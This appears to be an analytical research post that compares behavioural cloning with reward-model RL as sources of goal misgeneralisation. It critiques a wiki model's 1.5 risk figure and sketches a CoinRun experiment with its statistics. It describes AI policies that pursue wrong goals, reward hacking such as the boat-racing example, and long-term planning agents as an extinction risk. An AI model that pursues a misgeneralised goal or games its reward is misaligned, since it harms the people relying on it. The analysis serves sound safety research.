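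The predictor's uncertainty can make the KL penalty too small to prevent harmful actions. Suppose the person being imitated would take a harmful action with probability one in a billion, but the predictor has never seen the situation and gives it a probability of 1 in 100. If the RL policy always takes the action, its KL divergence is about 20.7 from the person but only 4.6 from the predictor. RL would then favour the action if the reward were large enough to outweigh the smaller penalty.

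Cohen and Hutter don't claim that such hybrids are safe. Their argument covers systems trained only to imitate, and they contrast these with RL agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk.

### Likelihood and severity

The two sides of this debate often argue about different quantities. The case against cloning is mostly about how often a policy learns a wrong goal, while Cohen and Hutter ask whether an imitator would cause the worst possible outcome. Expected harm depends on both:

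$$\text{expected harm}=P(\text{wrong goal})\times E[\text{harm}\mid\text{wrong goal}].$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cloning gives a policy a wrong goal 3 per cent of the time and RL does so 2 per cent of the time. If a wrong goal causes 10 units of harm on average in the cloned policy and 100 in the RL policy, the expected harm is 0.3 units for cloning and 2 for RL. Cloning would be 1.5 times as likely to produce a wrong goal, but RL would cause nearly seven times as much harm on average. A higher rate of wrong goals under cloning therefore wouldn't refute Cohen and Hutter.

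How much harm a wrong goal does also depends on how capable the policy is. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans with a learned model of the world and judges its plans with a learned reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the reward is wrong, it can also make the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. The same applies to a cloned policy that has learned to plan. Ngo and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks trained only by supervised learning develop goals, partly because they learn to mimic people who have them.

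How much the worst possible outcome matters, compared with how often a system goes wrong, depends on the decision. Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators restrict long-term planning agents without placing the same burdens on imitation learners, and they base that advice on how bad the worst outcome could be. A company choosing how to train a customer-service chatbot with few permissions has more reason to care about how often the chatbot goes wrong.

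## Where does the figure of 1.5 times the risk come from?

The figure of 1.5 comes from Longterm Wiki's *Goal Misgeneralization Probability Model* (2025), a web page that estimates the probability of goal failure under various conditions. To weigh how often a system goes wrong against how badly, a developer would need to know how often each training method produces a wrong goal, and the figure seems to provide part of that information.

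The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute launched Longterm Wiki in 2025 to help funders, researchers and policymakers set priorities in AI safety. Ozzie Gooen leads the project. Language models write the wiki's text, so a percentage without a citation may be a model's guess.

### The formula

The model takes a base probability, which depends on the type of distribution shift $S$, and multiplies it by four modifiers:

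$$P=P_{\text{base}}(S)\times M_{\text{spec}}\times M_{\text{cap}}\times M_{\text{div}}\times M_{\text{align}}.$$

The base probability is 3.6 per cent for a superficial shift, such as a move from simulation to reality, and 10.0 per cent for a moderate one, such as use in another culture. It is 21.8 per cent for a significant shift, such as a change from cooperation to competition, and 27.7 per cent for an extreme one, such as a move from evaluation to autonomous operation. The table gives the range of each modifier.

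| Modifier | What it describes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_{\text{spec}}$ | How well the training objective captures the aim | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| $M_{\text{cap}}$ | Capability, from below human to superhuman | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| $M_{\text{div}}$ | Variety of the training data | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $M_{\text{align}}$ | Alignment method | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The modifier for alignment method ranges from "Interpretability-verified" at the low end to "Behavioral cloning only" at the high end. If the other three modifiers are 1, a policy trained only by cloning has a 21.8% × 1.5 = 32.7% probability of failure under a significant shift, compared with 8.7% for a policy at the low end.

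### What the 1.5 is relative to

Longterm Wiki doesn't derive the 1.5 or cite a source for it. It also gives no value for reward modelling, so the comparison people draw between cloning and reward modelling isn't in the model. If reward modelling had a modifier of 1, cloning would carry 1.5 times its risk. If the modifier were 1.2, cloning would carry 1.25 times the risk, and if it were 1.5, the risks would be equal.

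Cloning has the highest value on the scale, so no other method can be riskier in this model. The model therefore assumes that cloning is at least as risky as reward modelling, which is the point in dispute.

The two ends of the scale can also apply to the same policy. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network, and researchers can use it after any kind of training, so a developer could clone a policy and then inspect it for signs of a wrong goal. The page gives no rule for deciding whether that policy's modifier should be 0.4, 1.5 or something in between.

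The low end, 0.4, is also hypothetical. According to the page's list of unknowns, it applies only if interpretability succeeds, which is expected to require technical breakthroughs over two to five years.

The same list gives the estimates an uncertainty of ±50 per cent because language models may generalise differently from RL agents. The base probability of 21.8 per cent therefore has a range of 10.9 to 32.7 per cent. The top of that range equals the estimate for cloning, so the estimated effect of cloning is no larger than the page's uncertainty about the base probability.

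### Problems in the arithmetic

Longterm Wiki calculates each base probability by multiplying three others: the probability that the system's capability carries over to the new setting, the probability that its goal fails if the capability does carry over, and the probability that such a failure causes significant harm. It gives the first two for each type of shift and says it assumed 50 to 70 per cent for the third. Dividing each base probability by the product of the first two gives the harm probability that the page must have used.

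| Shift | Capability carries over | Goal then fails | Base probability | Implied probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial | 85% | 12% | 3.6% | 35% |
| Moderate | 65% | 28% | 10.0% | 55% |
| Significant | 55% | 55% | 21.8% | 72% |
| Extreme | 45% | 75% | 27.7% | 82% |

Only the moderate shift falls within the stated range. If the probability of harm were fixed at 60 per cent, the four base probabilities would be 6.1, 10.9, 18.2 and 20.3 per cent. The highest would be about three times the lowest, rather than nearly eight times as on the page. Much of the apparent effect of a larger shift therefore comes from an unstated rise in the probability of harm.

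The page labels these products as the probability of misgeneralisation, but they are probabilities of harmful misgeneralisation. A modifier of 1.5 could therefore mean that cloned policies learn wrong goals more often, or that their wrong goals do more harm. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation depends on distinguishing between the two.

The modifiers can also produce probabilities above 100 per cent. The four highest multiply to 12.6, which turns 27.7 per cent into 349 per cent. With just two of them, a superhuman system trained only by cloning would have a 125 per cent probability of failure under an extreme shift. The page's range for that shift is 13 to 51 per cent, which can't come from applying the full set of modifiers.

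Even by itself, the cloning modifier can give a probability above 100 per cent. Under an extreme shift, the goal already fails in 75 per cent of the cases where capability carries over. If cloning made this 1.5 times as likely, the probability would be 112.5 per cent.

One fix would be to multiply odds instead of probabilities, which keeps the result below 100 per cent even with all four modifiers at their highest. A probability of 21.8 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.279. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.418, or a probability of 29.5 per cent. But that is only 1.35 times the original probability, so the 1.5 would no longer be a relative risk.

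### The evidence behind the model

The page supports its estimates with what it calls a meta-analysis of more than 60 cases. The evidence table lists and pools three sources, none of which is a study of behavioural cloning.

| Source named on the page | Capability carries over | Goal then fails | Harm then follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco et al., CoinRun | 95% | 89% | 60% |
| Krakovna et al., gaming examples | 87% | 73% | 41% |
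| Shah et al., synthetic tasks | 78% | 65% | 35% |
| Pooled | 87% | 76% | 45% |

The pooled row is the plain average of the other three. A meta-analysis normally gives more weight to studies with more data, but the page doesn't report how many of the cases came from each source. Multiplying across the pooled row gives 29.8 per cent, which is higher than the base probability for even the most extreme shift. The base probabilities therefore don't follow from the pooled evidence, and the page doesn't explain where they came from.

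The cases also mix goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming, which includes reward hacking. Shah and colleagues don't count specification gaming as goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the specification is correct. The page's examples include a boat in a racing game that keeps hitting targets instead of finishing the race. If the boat does this because hitting targets earns points, it has learned to do what it was rewarded for. This shows the danger of a bad reward, so it is odd evidence for a model in which cloning is the riskiest method.

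The percentages for CoinRun don't match the paper. Langosco and colleagues report a figure of 89 per cent, but for a different game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. It had generalised by colour instead of shape. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines and not gems.

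Someone may have read the 95 per cent off Langosco and colleagues' graph of their CoinRun results. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on the training levels. A low failure rate there would show that the agent could play the original game, but not that its skill carried over to levels where the coin had been moved. Langosco and colleagues didn't measure harm, so the 60 per cent for harm has no counterpart in their paper.

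As for the third row, Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show goal failure, so an average over them would be weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

The references have similar problems. The link labelled Krakovna et al. leads to a paper by Fang and Cano, and the page uses the same link for Langosco et al. and Shah et al. It also lists a 2022 paper by Pan et al. as being about how scale affects goal misgeneralisation. This is probably *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which Langosco and colleagues cite and which is about faulty rewards.

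The wiki's separate page on goal misgeneralisation reverses the CoinRun result. It says the designers wanted the agent to finish the level, but the agent ignored the end and went to the coin. The page also describes an agent that learned to match the colours of keys and chests. But in the actual experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they switched to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it needed only half.

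The metadata for the probability model lists an unfinished limitations section with six placeholders. It also gives a base rate of 20 to 60 per cent for significant shifts, whereas the page itself gives 21.8 per cent.

The page adds no evidence that cloning makes wrong goals more likely, and its figure of 1.5 deserves no more weight than an uncited opinion. The figure is a guess that could still be close to the truth, and the other reasons for suspecting cloning don't depend on this page.

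### An experiment that could measure it

A real estimate would require two groups of policies that differ only in how they learned. CoinRun would be a convenient place to start because its two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level, are easy to tell apart.

Researchers could train an expert to collect the coin wherever it lies. They would then record the expert on levels where the coin is always at the end, which introduces the spurious feature. Some recordings should include random actions, as in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, so that the dataset contains both good and bad runs.

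The researchers would train one group of policies to clone the expert's actions from the best runs. For the other group, they would fit a reward model to comparisons of runs from the whole collection, then train the policies by RL to raise the reward model's score. Both groups would use the same network design and start from the same sets of random weights. The researchers would then move the coin and test every policy without further training.

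The groups would still differ in one way besides the training signal, because only the second would practise the game. A third group, trained by RL on the game's true reward, would help show what caused any failures. If it failed as often as the group with the learned reward, errors in the reward model would probably not be the main problem.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the coin moved in a small share of the training levels. When the coin never moves, both goals fit the demonstrations and the comparisons equally well, so the result depends mainly on which goal is easier to learn under each kind of training. Moving the coin in a few levels would show which method makes better use of evidence against the wrong goal.

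### Counting the failures

Each test run can end in success, goal failure or capability failure. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training levels and goal failures on the altered ones. A comparison of methods should count both on the altered levels, because a run in which the agent dies early can't show whether it learned a wrong goal. The invented counts below show how much the choice of levels matters.

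| Result on altered levels | Cloned, 100 runs | Reward-trained, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 30 | 54 |
| Misses the coin and reaches the end | 30 | 36 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 40 | 10 |

Across all runs, cloning produces fewer goal failures than reward training, 30 against 36, for a relative risk of 0.83. But among the runs in which the policy stays alive and keeps moving, 30 of 60 cloned runs and 36 of 90 reward-trained runs end in goal failure. The relative risk is then 50 per cent divided by 40 per cent, or 1.25. Counting both kinds of failure together would give 70 failures against 46, and a relative risk of 1.52.

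All three ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The first compares how often policies would skilfully do the wrong thing in use. The second compares what policies have learned to pursue, given that they can play, and is closer to the claim about cloning. It also gives some idea of what would happen if better training made the cloned policies competent without changing their goals. The third can rise above 1 just because cloned policies are clumsy, as most of the confused ones in the control experiments were.

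As in the original CoinRun experiment, the researchers would also need a baseline for coins collected by accident.

### Calculating the relative risk

Suppose that a simpler experiment finds $a=30$ goal failures in $n_1=100$ cloned runs and $b=20$ in $n_2=100$ reward-trained runs. The relative risk is

$$RR=\frac{a/n_1}{b/n_2}=\frac{0.30}{0.20}=1.5.$$

This matches the wiki's number, but chance could have produced much of the difference. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

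$$SE=\sqrt{\frac1a-\frac1{n_1}+\frac1b-\frac1{n_2}}=\sqrt{\frac1{30}-\frac1{100}+\frac1{20}-\frac1{100}}\approx0.252.$$

The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.92 to 2.46. These counts would therefore be compatible with cloning being anywhere from slightly safer to more than twice as risky.

If the true rates were 30 and 20 per cent, the researchers would need about 300 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of getting an interval entirely above 1. With 90 failures against 60, the interval would be 1.13 to 1.99. That would be good evidence that cloning was riskier on this task, though the size of the difference would still be uncertain.

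The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so each should come from a separately trained network. If one cloned network played all 300 levels, the interval would describe that network and not cloning as a method. This matters because two of Codevilla and colleagues' driving policies had different faults even though they differed only in their random seed. Langosco and colleagues' RL agents each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 300 would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a laboratory, at least in a game this simple.

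For a language model, the same design could use one set of paired responses. SFT would train the model to copy the preferred responses, while RL would use a reward model trained on the pairs. Shuieh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with planted features, but they measured accuracy and tested direct preference training instead of RL on a learned reward. Researchers counting goal failures would have to plant a feature that leads to a recognisable wrong aim, such as agreeing with the user, and check separately that the model could still give the right answer.

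### Why the ratio would change from task to task

Even a precise estimate of the relative risk would apply only to the task it was measured on, partly because the ratio depends on how often reward-trained policies fail at that task. If they fail 80 per cent of the time, the relative risk of cloning can't be higher than 1.25, because cloned policies can't fail more than 100 per cent of the time. If they fail 2 per cent of the time and cloned policies fail 6 per cent of the time, the relative risk is 3, although the difference is only four percentage points.

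The rates also depend on the training data. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced goal failure. Langosco and colleagues found the failure harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The same RL method therefore needed much more variety in the maze than in CoinRun. The relative risk would change with the amount of variety unless cloning responded to variety in the same way.

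The relative risk also depends on what causes failures in the benchmark's tasks. Cloning tends to fail when the policy can observe its own past actions, while reward modelling tends to fail when there are few comparisons near the dangerous behaviour. Suppose that cloning leads to a wrong goal in 30 per cent of runs on a task of the first kind and 10 per cent on a task of the second, and that reward modelling does so in 10 and 30 per cent. The relative risk for cloning is then 3 on the first task and one-third on the second. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 1. If it contains three times as many of the first, the figure is 1.67, though neither method has changed.

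A developer choosing between the methods would therefore need to know each method's rate of wrong goals on tasks like their own, not just the ratio. In 10,000 uses, a relative risk of 1.5 could mean 3 wrong goals instead of 2, or 3,000 instead of 2,000.
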